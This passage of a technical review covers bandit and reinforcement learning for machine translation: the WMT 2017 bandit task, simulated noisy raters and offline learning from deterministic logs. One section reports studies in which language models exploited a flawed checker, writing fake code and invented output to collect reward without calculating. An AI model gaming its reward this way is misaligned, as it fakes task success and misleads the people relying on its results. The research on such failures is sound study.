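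Pairwise preferences gave mixed results. The neural version learned quickly, like the log-linear version of Sokolov and colleagues. On news commentary it gained 1.72 points from 14,000 better-or-worse judgments, and 1.79 from 8,000 judgments that also included the size of the difference. Both amounts are less than half a pass through the data, and people could realistically supply that much feedback. On TED talks it gained at most 0.26 points. The best step size on held-out TED text was a hundredth of the one for single scores, and the score on parliamentary debates hardly moved either, so the system had barely changed. Kreutzer and colleagues did not report the single-score algorithm's gain after the same few thousand rounds, so it is uncertain whether the pairwise method learns faster.

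The bandit systems kept more of their old ability than systems trained further on references. After adapting to TED talks, the bandit system had lost 2 points on parliamentary debates and the supervised system more than 8. This is partly because the supervised system had changed more, but it also lost more for each point it gained, 0.71 against 0.33 on TED and 0.76 against 0.47 on news. The reason is probably that a bandit system only adjusts the probability of translations it already produces, while training on references can push a system toward wording it would never have chosen. Keeping more of the old ability helps a service that has to handle old and new kinds of text with a single system.

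Readers may not notice such gains. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that the Google team behind the original GLEU score had also raised BLEU with reinforcement learning, but human evaluators saw no corresponding improvement. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) gives slightly more favorable evidence from systems trained on learned quality scores instead of hidden references. In a small preference study in four languages, people could perceive the large gains in automatic scores but not the small ones. By that standard, readers might have noticed the neural gains of 2017, but probably not the 1.26 points of 2015.

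### The shared task of 2017

Amazon and Heidelberg University then tried the design under harder conditions in a competition at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference where research groups compare systems on common tasks. They wanted to find algorithms that learn quickly from weak feedback and translate well while learning.

Teams first trained a German-to-English system on up to 5.5 million sentence pairs of general text, such as news, parliamentary debates and web pages, and then connected it to an Amazon server. A practice service with 40,000 product sentences let them tune their algorithms over several passes. The final service had 1,297,974 sentences and allowed one attempt at each, sending the next German sentence only after the team had submitted a translation of the current one. To track progress, Sokolov and colleagues embedded the same 4,000 test sentences at 12 points in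 the sequence.

The organizers originally planned to combine several quality models to produce the feedback, according to the task page by WMT (2017). Conference slides by Sokolov and colleagues explain that they later dropped this plan to avoid complicating the task. The server returned only smoothed sentence-BLEU.

The product descriptions were difficult text because they were full of brand names, sizes and abbreviations, and the average entry had fewer than seven words or symbols, compared with 23 in the general text. The hidden references were also far from literal. They were machine translations that Amazon's editors had corrected for the company's shop, with instructions to make them readable, fix typos and remove irrelevant details. For example, the reference for "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" (burning time: at least 40 hours) was "40 hour minimum burn time".

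About half of the pairs came from editors who had worked in the opposite direction, from English into German. The organizers swapped the two sides, so the reference was the original English text, even when it was clumsy. For example, a German phrase meaning "for strong, shiny nails" had the reference "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine", which shares only two words with the literal translation.

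*LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning* (Wisniewski, 2017) gives examples of the resulting scores. Wisniewski's system received less than one point out of 100 for translating "einfach genial und absolut cool!" as "simply brilliant and totally cool!", but all 100 for copying a product code unchanged. A human reader would be unlikely to rate the two outputs this way. The low scores in this competition therefore reflect the references as much as the translations.

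### Who took part, and what they built

Eight teams registered, four used the practice service and only two began the full sequence. The organizers entered most of the systems in the final ranking, including log-linear and neural learners and static versions that translated the same text without learning from it. They also trained "oracle" systems on the hidden references as an upper limit.

Wisniewski, at the French laboratory LIMSI, combined two methods. A linear model learned to predict the reward of a translation from 32 features, and an adapted version of his phrase-based system chose the candidate with the highest predicted reward. A second algorithm, UCB1, decided for each sentence whether to use the original or the adapted system. It picks the system j with the highest value of

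x̄_j + √(2 log t / n_j)

where x̄_j is the system's mean reward so far, n_j the number of times it has been used and t the number of rounds. The second term is large for a system that has had few chances, so UCB1 keeps returning to it now and then. This turns translation into a bandit problem with two arms instead of 10^94.

The approach failed because the adapted system was worse. On the practice data, the original system alone earned a total reward of 6,970, while the combination earned 6,534. UCB1 worked as intended and chose the original system 91% of the time. The weak part was reward prediction, which had a mean squared error of about 0.06, or a typical error of 0.24, when the original system's average reward was only about 0.17. Leaving out rewards below 0.1 to exclude good translations with unsuitable references helped very little. Wisniewski also suspected that changing a few weights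 gave the system too little room to adapt.

The University of Maryland's entry had the best result of any system that had not been trained on the hidden references, and it used no feedback. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, collected German product sentences from the servers in advance. They built one language model from these and another from general text, and ranked the general sentences by how much better the first model predicted them than the second did. They trained their translation system only on the sentences that most resembled product descriptions. On the practice server, training on the top-ranked 30% of sentences instead of all of them raised the average score from 18.7 to 20.2.

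For the final sequence, they assigned each sentence at random to one of six systems. The systems' average scores ranged from 18.1 to 20.1, with a mean of 19.1. Using only the best system would have earned a total of about 261,000 instead of the official 248,333. A Maryland system without data selection, but with beam search (a more thorough search for the most probable translation), averaged 18.7, ahead of every bandit learner in the final ranking. The choice of starting system and search method therefore mattered more than learning from over a million scores.

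The Maryland team also tried the actor-critic algorithm. Sampling translations for exploration lowered the BLEU score by about 3 points at first, and the system needed some 40,000 scored sentences on the practice server to recover. That number may be too low, because the team had already trained the critic on 320,000 scores from the same server. On the final server, a bug sent some translations in the wrong order, so they received scores near zero, and the team had no complete result for this method.

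### Results of the competition

The table lists the total reward over the full sequence and the average per sentence, for most of the systems that finished.

| System | Feedback it learned from | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German source copied unchanged | none | 64,482 | 0.050 |
| Log-linear, static | none | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Log-linear, expected reward, best version | scores | 225,535 | 0.174 |
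| Log-linear, parameter perturbation | scores | 208,465 | 0.161 |
| Neural, static | none | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural, expected reward | scores | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Neural, with average-reward baseline | scores | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Maryland, domain-adapted | none | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Log-linear oracle | references | 499,578 | 0.385 |
| Neural oracle | references | 780,580 | 0.601 |

The neural system was the only learner to earn more than its own static version. Its 7% gain closed less than 3% of the gap to the neural oracle. That gap overstates the possible improvement, because the oracle had trained on the sentences it was translating and could partly reproduce them from memory. But the neural system also did worse than Maryland's, which had needed only untranslated German text.

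All the log-linear learners had a lower total reward than their static system. That total includes the reward lost while exploring, which a static system avoids, so a learner could end with better weights and still have a lower total. The results on the embedded test sentences give little reason to think that this happened on a large scale. The organizers wrote in their paper that static systems always stayed ahead in corpus BLEU on these sentences. In their slides, they reported that one log-linear learner improved on its static version, but that no system improved steadily. The neural learner had the best average sentence-BLEU but did worse on corpus BLEU. It had learned to raise the score it was given, which was not quite the same as improving corpus BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality.

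The average-reward baseline had helped Kreutzer and colleagues, but here it took the neural learner from 7% above its static version to 4% below. The organizers did not explain the reversal. The free references may explain it. Without a baseline, a good translation with a score of 0.01 causes almost no update. With a running mean of 0.17, the same translation has a reward of −0.16, and the system makes it less probable. If many good translations had undeservedly low scores, the baseline would have caused the system to penalize them instead of barely updating on them. The log-linear learners all used the baseline too. This explanation remains a guess, as the organizers ran each version only once on the full sequence.

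A shortage of scores doesn't explain the modest result, because the neural learner used about 700,000, nearly as many as the 755,000 that produced the 4-point gain on news commentary. The two experiments differ in several ways, including language and scoring formula, but the most obvious differences are that the earlier system could try each sentence many times and that its references were ordinary translations. Readers on a real website wouldn't rate the same sentence repeatedly for one system, although they at least wouldn't compare it with an editor's free rewriting.

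### Does the reward matter at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, arguing that such training mostly strengthens a system's existing preferences, whatever the reward. Their German-to-English system rose from 30.31 to 30.73 BLEU with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 when every translation received a reward of 1. A constant reward contains no information, and its updates cancel out on average. If a system gives "storm" a probability of 0.9, about nine samples in ten will be "storm", and each makes the word slightly more probable. The tenth will be another word, which makes "storm" less probable by nine times as much. But a network rarely meets exactly the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts it never samples the other word. In a simplified simulation with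 a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, the correct one became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In about half of the contexts where the real system's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that Choshen and colleagues had tested a case with little to learn, because their scored sentences came from the kind of text the system had already trained on. They repeated the test by adapting a German-to-English system from another domain to TED talks. It started at 20.35 BLEU. A constant reward sharpened its probabilities more than real rewards did, yet brought no improvement, or a tenth of a point at best with a smaller learning rate. Real rewards raised the score to 22.62, and to 24.53 with the average-reward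 baseline. When the system could sample five translations per sentence and compare their scores, it reached 27.08, not far from the 29.38 achieved by training on references. On text like its original training data, the largest gain was about half a point. The reply is convincing for domain adaptation, which is what the bandit experiments attempted. The other half of the objection still holds, since a good system gains little from further scores on familiar text.

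The same dispute has arisen over language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier findings that random rewards improved reasoning in one model family, Qwen, and suggests that such rewards reinforce answers a model is already likely to give, an effect known as sharpening. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared sharpening alone with rewards for correct answers, using three small models on mathematics problems. Rewards for correct answers gave larger and more stable gains than sharpening, which helped only to a limited extent.

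## Simulations of coarse, inconsistent and skewed raters

In the shared task and the simulations before it, the learner received exactly the score it had to raise. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the gain would remain if the scores were more like human ratings. They treated sentence-BLEU as the true quality of a translation and distorted that score before passing it to the learner, using a separate formula for each of three habits of human raters. People use only a few grades (granularity), they give the same translation different ratings (variance), and some are harsher or more generous than an expert (skew).

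### One score under three distortions

To imitate coarse grades, the program rounds the true score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to one of g + 1 evenly spaced values:

s′ = round(g · s) / g

Setting g = 5 gives six grades, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a score of 0.34 becomes 0.4. Setting g = 1 gives only two, like a thumbs down and a thumbs up, and 0.34 becomes 0. Most sentence-BLEU scores are closer to 0 than to 1, so the learner rarely receives the top grades.

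To model variance, Nguyen and colleagues needed data on real raters. They used 7,200 sentences from a WMT evaluation in which several Mechanical Turk workers had compared each machine translation with a reference and rated how well it kept the meaning. The researchers took the average rating of a translation as its true score and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. Workers mostly agreed about terrible and excellent translations and disagreed about middling ones. Two straight lines describe the standard deviation, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

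σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50

σ(s) = 67 − 0.67s otherwise

The learner receives a random number from a normal distribution whose mean is the score s and whose variance is λσ(s)², where λ = 1 reproduces the spread of the human ratings. For a score of 34, the standard deviation is about 22 points, so two thirds of the ratings fall between 12 and 56. For a score of 50, it is 33.5 points, a third of the scale. The formula doesn't keep ratings within the scale, and about 6% of those for a score of 34 would be negative. The paper presents the spread of the human ratings as the variance of experts, although the workers who gave them were not experts.

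For skew, the program raises the score to a power:

s′ = s^ρ

An exponent above 1 simulates a harsh rater, and an exponent below 1 simulates a generous one. The table shows the results of all three formulas for two translations, one slightly better than the other.

| Simulated rater | True score 0.34 | True score 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Six grades (g = 5) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two grades (g = 1) | 0 | 0 |
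| Human-level variance (λ = 1), two thirds of ratings | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.74 |
| A fifth of human variance (λ = 0.2), two thirds of ratings | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Very harsh (ρ = 4) | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Very generous (ρ = 0.25) | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Rounding and skew never put the worse translation ahead, though rounding can make the two ratings equal. Variance often puts the worse translation ahead. With variance at the human level, a single rating of each would favor the worse translation 38% of the time. With 30 ratings of each, the averages would be in the wrong order only about 5% of the time.

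### Exact scores compared with references

Nguyen and colleagues first ran their learner with undistorted scores, on German-to-English and Chinese-to-English transcripts of TED talks. The starting systems had trained on 186,000 and 190,000 sentence pairs. The systems then received one score per sentence for about 165,000 sentences, also from TED talks, so this was not domain adaptation. The learner was the actor-critic algorithm, in which a second network estimates a baseline for each word. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting systems in the ordinary way for one pass on the reference translations of those sentences.

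The results use two measures. Per-sentence BLEU is the average score of translations that the system samples at random for the feedback sentences. Held-out BLEU is the corpus BLEU on separate test sentences, where the system picks the most probable word at each step. The "weak" starting systems in the table had made one pass through their training data instead of about ten.

| Starting system | Measure | Before | Gain from scores | Gain from references |
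|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | per-sentence | 38.26 | 2.82 | 0.07 |
| German | held-out | 24.94 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Chinese | per-sentence | 32.79 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | held-out | 13.73 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| German, weak | per-sentence | 19.15 | 7.07 | 2.94 |
| German, weak | held-out | 19.63 | 1.61 | 3.94 |
| Chinese, weak | per-sentence | 14.77 | 3.60 | 1.11 |
| Chinese, weak | held-out | 9.34 | 0.92 | 2.31 |

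Going by per-sentence BLEU, scores were far more useful than references, which would be remarkable. But there are two reasons to distrust this measure.

The sharpening that Choshen and colleagues later described will raise the score on randomly sampled translations even if the system's most probable translations stay the same. The weak German system gained 7.07 points on sampled translations but only 1.61 on held-out text, which suggests that sharpening accounts for much of the larger gain. A run with a constant reward could have measured this effect, but the experiment did not include one.

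Over 95% of the feedback sentences had also appeared in the starting system's training data, along with their references. The fully trained systems had gone through those references about ten times, so another pass could hardly raise the score. This repetition is a simpler explanation than Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that the systems had reached full capacity. They disclosed the overlap in a footnote, and the notes to the published code, *bandit-nmt* (khanhptnk, 2017), include a warning to be careful with the two datasets in other projects.

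The overlap also makes the learner's task easier than it would be on a website. The hidden reference behind each score was usually a translation that the system had already been trained on, so learning from the score partly meant recalling that translation. The held-out gains are better evidence because the test sentences did not overlap with the training data. These gains were modest, 0.9 to 1.8 points for 165,000 ratings, and training on references did better in three of the four comparisons. Larger gains in per-sentence BLEU, 6.73 points for German and 4.56 for Chinese, required five passes over the feedback sentences.

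### What each distortion cost

With six or more grades, the systems gained as much per-sentence BLEU as with exact scores. With fewer grades they gained less, but even binary scores led to a gain of at least one point. One point is nearly all of the original gain for Chinese (1.08) but little more than a third of the original gain for German. This is encouraging for services such as Google Translate that offer only two ratings.

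A simulated thumbs up always requires a score of about 0.5, whereas real readers would have different thresholds. This variation could help. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 34% of readers would approve of a translation with a score of 0.34, so the average rating would equal the true score. Each rating would be very noisy, though, with a standard deviation of 0.47 compared with 0.22 in the variance model.

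Variance in the ratings did the most harm. The learner lost none of its per-sentence gain at a fifth of the human variance, but lost about 30% of it in both languages at the full human variance. The gain shrank quickly with still more variance, although the systems remained better than at the start even at five times the human level.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that realistic noise does not significantly reduce the reward or the held-out score, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% loss. In their 2020 survey, Kreutzer and colleagues cited the same simulation to illustrate how badly translation systems can handle human-level noise. That interpretation seems too pessimistic, since most of the gain remained.

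Noise of this kind slows learning without stopping it. For the three translations of the thunderstorm headline, the updates had a variance of 0.024 with the mean reward as baseline, and human-level noise adds another 0.024. By the convergence bound of Sokolov and colleagues, doubling the variance would roughly double the number of ratings needed. Nguyen and colleagues allowed only one pass, so slower learning showed up as a smaller gain.

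Skew mattered only when it was extreme. For most exponents, the systems kept at least 90% of their gain. Very generous ratings did not reduce the gain for Chinese and reduced it by 7% for German. Very harsh ratings, with an exponent of 4, reduced the gain for Chinese by 35%. Such a rater turns 0.3 into 0.008 (the paper gives "less than 0.08", which is correct but ten times the actual value) and 0.8 into 0.41. Differences between mediocre translations almost vanish, and the few good ones determine most of the updates.

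The critic may have added to the damage, because Nguyen and colleagues had trained it on undistorted scores. At first it would have predicted about 0.34 for a translation that the harsh rater gave 0.013. Until the critic adjusted, training would have lowered the probability of nearly every translation the system sampled.

Each run had only one kind of distortion, and in that respect the tests were milder than real use, where a reader rating on a five-star scale can be coarse, inconsistent and harsh at once. Every rating in a skew run also had the same exponent, although non-experts tend to be either harsh or generous, according to the paper. Mixing harsh and generous raters is much worse than having only one kind, because a poor translation can then score higher than a good one. A translation with a true score of 0.1 gets 0.56 from the very generous rater, while one with a true score of 0.8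 gets 0.41 from the very harsh rater.

Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, applied the same three distortions to an easier problem. Their learner only chose which of eight finished systems should translate each sentence. On a mixture of talks, patents and general text, rounding and variance barely hurt translation quality, because with only eight options, each one collects many ratings and the noise averages out. Skew lowered the BLEU of two of the three algorithms, from 48.9 to 45.2 and from 35.0 to 33.1, and slightly raised the third's. The smaller changes may be due to chance, since one algorithm scored 2.5 points higher with noisy ratings than with exact ones.

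Skew can mislead such a learner because it can change the order of average scores, even though it never changes the order of two single translations. Suppose one system always scores 0.45, while another scores 0.1 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The steady system has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. A rater with an exponent of 4 gives them averages of 0.04 and 0.12, so the erratic system ranks higher. It is uncertain whether this happened in the experiment, because Naradowsky and colleagues described their rater as harsh but set the skew to 0.25, which would be generous in the original formula.

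### Noise that depends on the rater or the sentence

The variance model uses the same formula for every rater and sentence, so the spread of the ratings depends only on the true score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that real noise probably depends on the input.

Later measurements support the assumption that raters differ. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared professional raters who had marked errors in similar amounts of text from the same systems. The raters' overall scores lay within 20% of the mean for English-to-German and within 30% for Chinese-to-English. One rater often marked passages as awkward in style, while another hardly ever did. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) predicted each rater's average score from those of two colleagues who had rated the same text. The prediction error was more than three times as large for the least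 predictable rater as for the most predictable. Some of this difference may come from the text, because raters had different batches and some passages are harder to judge.

Much of this variation doesn't change the average update. If a strict rater takes 0.2 off every translation of a sentence, the deduction works like a baseline and cancels out over many samples. It still adds variance, because the system can't distinguish a low rating due to a strict rater from one due to a bad translation. Larger disagreement about difficult sentences also leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the ratings remain centered on the true score.

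When errors depend on what the rater is comparing, they can do more or less harm than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from pairwise preferences. The preferences came from a program that was set to make mistakes, either at random or on particular kinds of pairs. With 30% of the preferences wrong, a running robot reached a final score of 473 when the mistakes were random, but only 182 when they fell on the pairs the learning system was least sure about.

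Confusing two nearly identical movements was often less damaging than making random mistakes, since it hardly matters which one the robot prefers. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model misjudged 46% of the pairs, mostly ones that looked alike, but the learner still did far better than with the same share of random mistakes. By analogy, a translation rater who constantly mixes up scores of 0.50 and 0.52 does little harm.

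Research on language models also studies this problem. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong preference as dependent on the content and the two responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats learning from such errors as an open problem, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Its estimates of the share of wrong labels in four public datasets range from 1.4% to 48%. Such a wide range is hard to interpret, and some of the supposed errors may be differences of opinion.

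### Errors that a system can learn to exploit

None of the three distortions simulates a rater who responds to something other than quality. Such raters exist, and eBay's star ratings later turned out not to track translation quality. Recent studies of language models show why errors from such raters are more dangerous than random ones, though those studies used a program or another model to check answers to mathematics or coding problems, not people to rate translations.

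*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a particular word, and a model can learn to produce that property.

For random errors in binary ratings there is a simple formula. Suppose readers approve of a bad translation with probability a and reject a good one with probability b. Good translations then have an average rating of 1 − b and bad ones an average of a, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

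J = 1 − a − b

If both probabilities are 0.2, J is 0.6, so the updates keep their direction but lose 40% of their strength. Learning should be possible whenever J is above zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower the final result when training time is fixed. The 2017 simulation fits this pattern. Tolerance for errors differs between models. One model reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Another collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

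How random errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a model wrote several programs for each task and learned by comparing their scores. Reversing all the scores for a task 10% of the time lowered the best result only from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing individual programs' scores at the same rate lowered it to 0.864, though with only two runs. The errors were drawn afresh each time, so this experiment, like the 2017 simulation, did not test a checker that repeatedly makes the same mistakes.

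Egashira and colleagues trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with a deliberate blind spot that made it accept any answer containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can begin with "Certainly" and still calculate properly, but once the checker accepts every answer, training gives the model no signal to improve. To use "python", the models wrote imitation program code and invented its output instead of calculating. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

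The same can happen with "bad weather over the capital" if readers give it 0.9 instead of its true score of 0.2. The system produces this translation only one time in ten at first, so the average error is 0.07. Human-level random noise has a much larger typical error on the same translations, about 0.27, but it averages out. "Bad weather" now has the highest reward, so with enough ratings it will get nearly all the probability, and almost every rating will then be wrong by 0.7.

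## Learning offline from the logs of a running translation service

In most of the experiments so far, the system updated its parameters as the scores came in. A company with millions of users has good reasons to avoid this. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler point out in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) that updating between requests adds delay, and that engineers want to test a new version before the public sees it. Kreutzer and colleagues add in their 2020 survey that some feedback is malicious, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive language from its users in 2016. A system can also learn the wrong thing from honest feedback and get worse while people are relying on it.

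Companies therefore store the feedback and train on it later. Each log entry holds a source sentence, the translation the user saw and the user's response. Researchers have to work out from these entries how users would have rated a different system's translations. This is called counterfactual learning. It is also called off-policy learning, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is a rule for choosing outputs.

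The log also contains ratings only for translations that the old system showed. Exploration means showing some people worse translations (it initially lowered the Maryland team's BLEU score by about 3 points), so commercial services usually show only the most probable translation, a practice called deterministic logging. If the old system always translates the German headline as "heavy storm over the capital", the log will never contain a rating of "heavy thunderstorm over the capital".

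### Correcting for the old system's choices

If the old system sampled its translations, there is a standard correction. Suppose it chose "heavy storm" with probability 0.6, "heavy thunderstorm" with 0.3 and "bad weather" with 0.1, and the rewards are again 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. A new system would use probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. In a log of 1,000 entries, "heavy thunderstorm" appears about 300 times, but the new system would have produced it 700 times, so each of these entries should count 2.33 times. Inverse propensity scoring applies the same correction to every entry t:

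V = (1/n) Σ R_t π(y_t | x_t) / μ(y_t | x_t)

Here n is the number of entries, R_t is the logged reward, π is the translation's probability under the new system, and μ is its probability under the old one, known as its propensity. In the example, the estimate averages 0.68, the new system's expected reward. But it can be very noisy, because a translation that the old system rarely chose gets a large weight.

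A deterministic log would contain "heavy storm" 1,000 times, with a propensity of 1. The estimate would then be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 instead of 0.68. The missing 0.58 is the reward the new system would earn with the other two translations. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimate for ranked lists, such as search results, likewise falls short by the expected reward of all the lists the old system never showed, however long the log is.

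Learning from such an estimate also fails. The estimate is highest, at 0.5, when the new system always produces "heavy storm", so maximizing it teaches the new system to copy the old one. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) similarly warns that missing alternatives can drastically mislead a learner in bandit problems in general.

According to Tanaka and colleagues, large companies still often log deterministically. Their solution uses randomness in users' clicks in place of randomness in the system, since users may click on any item in a list. It doesn't transfer to a service that shows a single translation.

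### Three objectives for deterministic logs

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried to learn from such logs anyway. Their simplest objective, deterministic propensity matching, sets every propensity to 1 and makes no attempt to correct the log:

V = (1/n) Σ R_t π(y_t | x_t)

Suppose the log has two entries, a good translation of one sentence with a reward of 0.9 and a bad translation of another sentence with a reward of 0.1. The model can raise the probability of both translations at once because they have different source sentences. The table shows the values of this plain objective and of the reweighted objective, explained below, for several pairs of probabilities.

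| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

The plain objective is highest when both translations have probability 1, so the system learns the bad one too. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that, for a log of any size in which all rewards are positive, the objective is highest when every logged translation has probability 1. With a deterministic log, the new system would then copy the old one on the logged sentences. Sampled logs with propensities have the same problem.

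The reweighted objective divides by the total probability of the logged translations:

V = Σ R_t π(y_t | x_t) / Σ π(y_t | x_t)

This makes V a weighted average of the logged rewards, so raising the probability of a bad translation lowers V. Each entry's update is proportional to (R_t − V) ∇log π(y_t | x_t), so V acts as a baseline. Suppose a good translation has reward 0.9, a bad one has reward 0.1, and both have probability 0.5. V is then 0.5, and the system raises the probability of the good translation (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) and lowers that of the bad one (0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4). If all rewards are equal, V doesn't change with the probabilities, so the system learns nothing and the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues found with constant rewards cannot occur.

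But the reweighted objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities. If the bad translation has probability 0, the objective is 0.9 whether the good one has probability 1 or 0.01. In the second case, the other 99% of the probability has gone to translations that nobody has rated, and they may be much worse. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that the objective reaches its maximum whenever at least one of the logged translations with the highest reward keeps some probability and all logged translations with lower rewards have none. In a large log, even translations with rewards just below the highest would need to have zero probability.

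The doubly controlled objective adds a reward estimator R̂, a model trained on the log to predict the reward of any translation, including translations that users never saw:

V = Σ (R_t − c R̂_t) π(y_t | x_t) / Σ π(y_t | x_t) + (c/n) Σ Σ R̂(x_t, y) π(y | x_t)

The first part is the reweighted objective, applied to the difference between the logged and the predicted reward. The second part is the average reward that the estimator predicts for the new system, over all candidates for all logged sentences. Suppose the estimator predicts 0.8 for the good translation and 0.3 for each alternative. If the system gives the good translation a probability of 1, the predicted reward for that sentence is 0.8. If the probability is 0.01, the predicted reward is about 0.3, so moving probability to poor alternatives no longer raises the objective. Moving probability away from the bad translation of the other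 sentence does raise it, if the estimator predicts more than 0.1 for the alternatives.

The constant c scales the estimator's predictions. Its best value follows from the formula for control variates, and setting c to 1 gives a simpler version.

Statisticians call the corresponding method for sampled logs "doubly robust" because its estimate is correct on average if either the propensities or the reward estimator is correct. A deterministic log removes this protection, because its propensities are all 1 and contain no information about translations missing from the log. For those translations, the result depends entirely on the estimator, so the system would learn to produce any unrated translation that the estimator overrated.

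### Early stopping and the problem of neural networks

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler propose early stopping as a simple remedy. Training ends when the score on a separate set of sentences stops improving, before the probabilities reach a useless extreme. Early stopping does not control where the freed probability goes, so they favor adding the reward estimator.

Reweighting is also impractical with a neural network, because its denominator is computed from the current probability of every logged translation, which takes too much memory. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a later workaround, one-step-late reweighting, which computes the denominator from the parameters of an earlier training step. It has worked with real human feedback in semantic parsing, where a system turns questions into database queries.

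But the workaround loses the main advantage of reweighting. The denominator no longer depends on the current parameters, so it changes the size of an update but not its direction. In the example with two entries, the system would again raise the probability of both translations.

The survey's other suggestion, subtracting the average reward, does make the system lower the probability of the bad translation. In live learning, where the system samples from its own probabilities, the effect of this baseline cancels out on average across the translations of each sentence, but it can't cancel out in a deterministic log, which has only one translation per sentence. If the average reward is 0.5 and the best possible translation of a difficult sentence earns 0.4, the system will learn to avoid that translation. The reweighted objective has the same fault, because it also compares translations of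 different sentences.

### Simulations on TED talks and news

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested their objectives by adapting two statistical systems to new domains. One, with 12 weights, translated TED talks from German into English. The other, with 14 weights, translated news commentary from French into English. Before adaptation, each system translated every training sentence in its new domain once, 122,000 for TED and 30,000 for news. A program stored each sentence's most probable translation with its sentence-BLEU score, computed from a hidden reference.

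During learning, the program looked for the logged translation among the new system's 1,000 best candidates for each sentence. The researchers also sharpened the system's probabilities with the equivalent of a temperature of 0.2. This turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0001, so that training concentrates on the translation the system would show. They computed the reweighted objective over batches of 10,000 or 30,000 entries, since smaller batches might make the denominator unreliable.

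For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with logs of sampled translations and known propensities, and they also tuned the same systems on the references. The table gives BLEU scores on the test sets, without results for the plain objective.

| Domain and type of log | Starting system | Reweighted | With estimator, c = 1 | With estimator, computed c | Tuned on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
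| TED, deterministic | 22.76 | +0.67 | +1.41 | +2.02 | 25.58 |
| TED, sampled | 22.76 | +0.58 | +2.04 | +2.09 | 25.58 |
| News, deterministic | 25.27 | +0.94 | +1.05 | +1.13 | 28.08 |
| News, sampled | 25.27 | +0.81 | +1.18 | +0.95 | 28.08 |

At best, learning from a deterministic log closed 72% of the gap to the reference-tuned system on TED talks and 40% on news. On TED, most of the gain came from the estimator. On news, reweighting alone achieved nearly as much, and computing c made little difference because c never rose above 1.14, compared with an average of 1.35 on TED.

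Learning from a log also needs less feedback. The 2015 simulation on news commentary gained 1.26 points from 4.3 million scores, while this one gained 1.13 from 30,000. The comparison is rough because the starting systems differed, but reusing scores is a plausible reason for such a large difference. A learner that samples a new translation on every pass needs a new score each time, while one that works from a log can reuse the same scores, which matters a great deal when people provide them.

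Sampled logs were hardly better than deterministic ones. Only one of the six comparisons, TED with c = 1, showed a significant difference, and the best result from a deterministic log was about as good. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that deterministic logging was acceptable, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a failure to find differences on test sets of two or three thousand sentences. The two kinds of log may also have been very similar. If the researchers sampled from the sharpened probabilities, most samples would have been the most probable translation, and they do not report how often the logs differed.

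### A poor judge of single sentences

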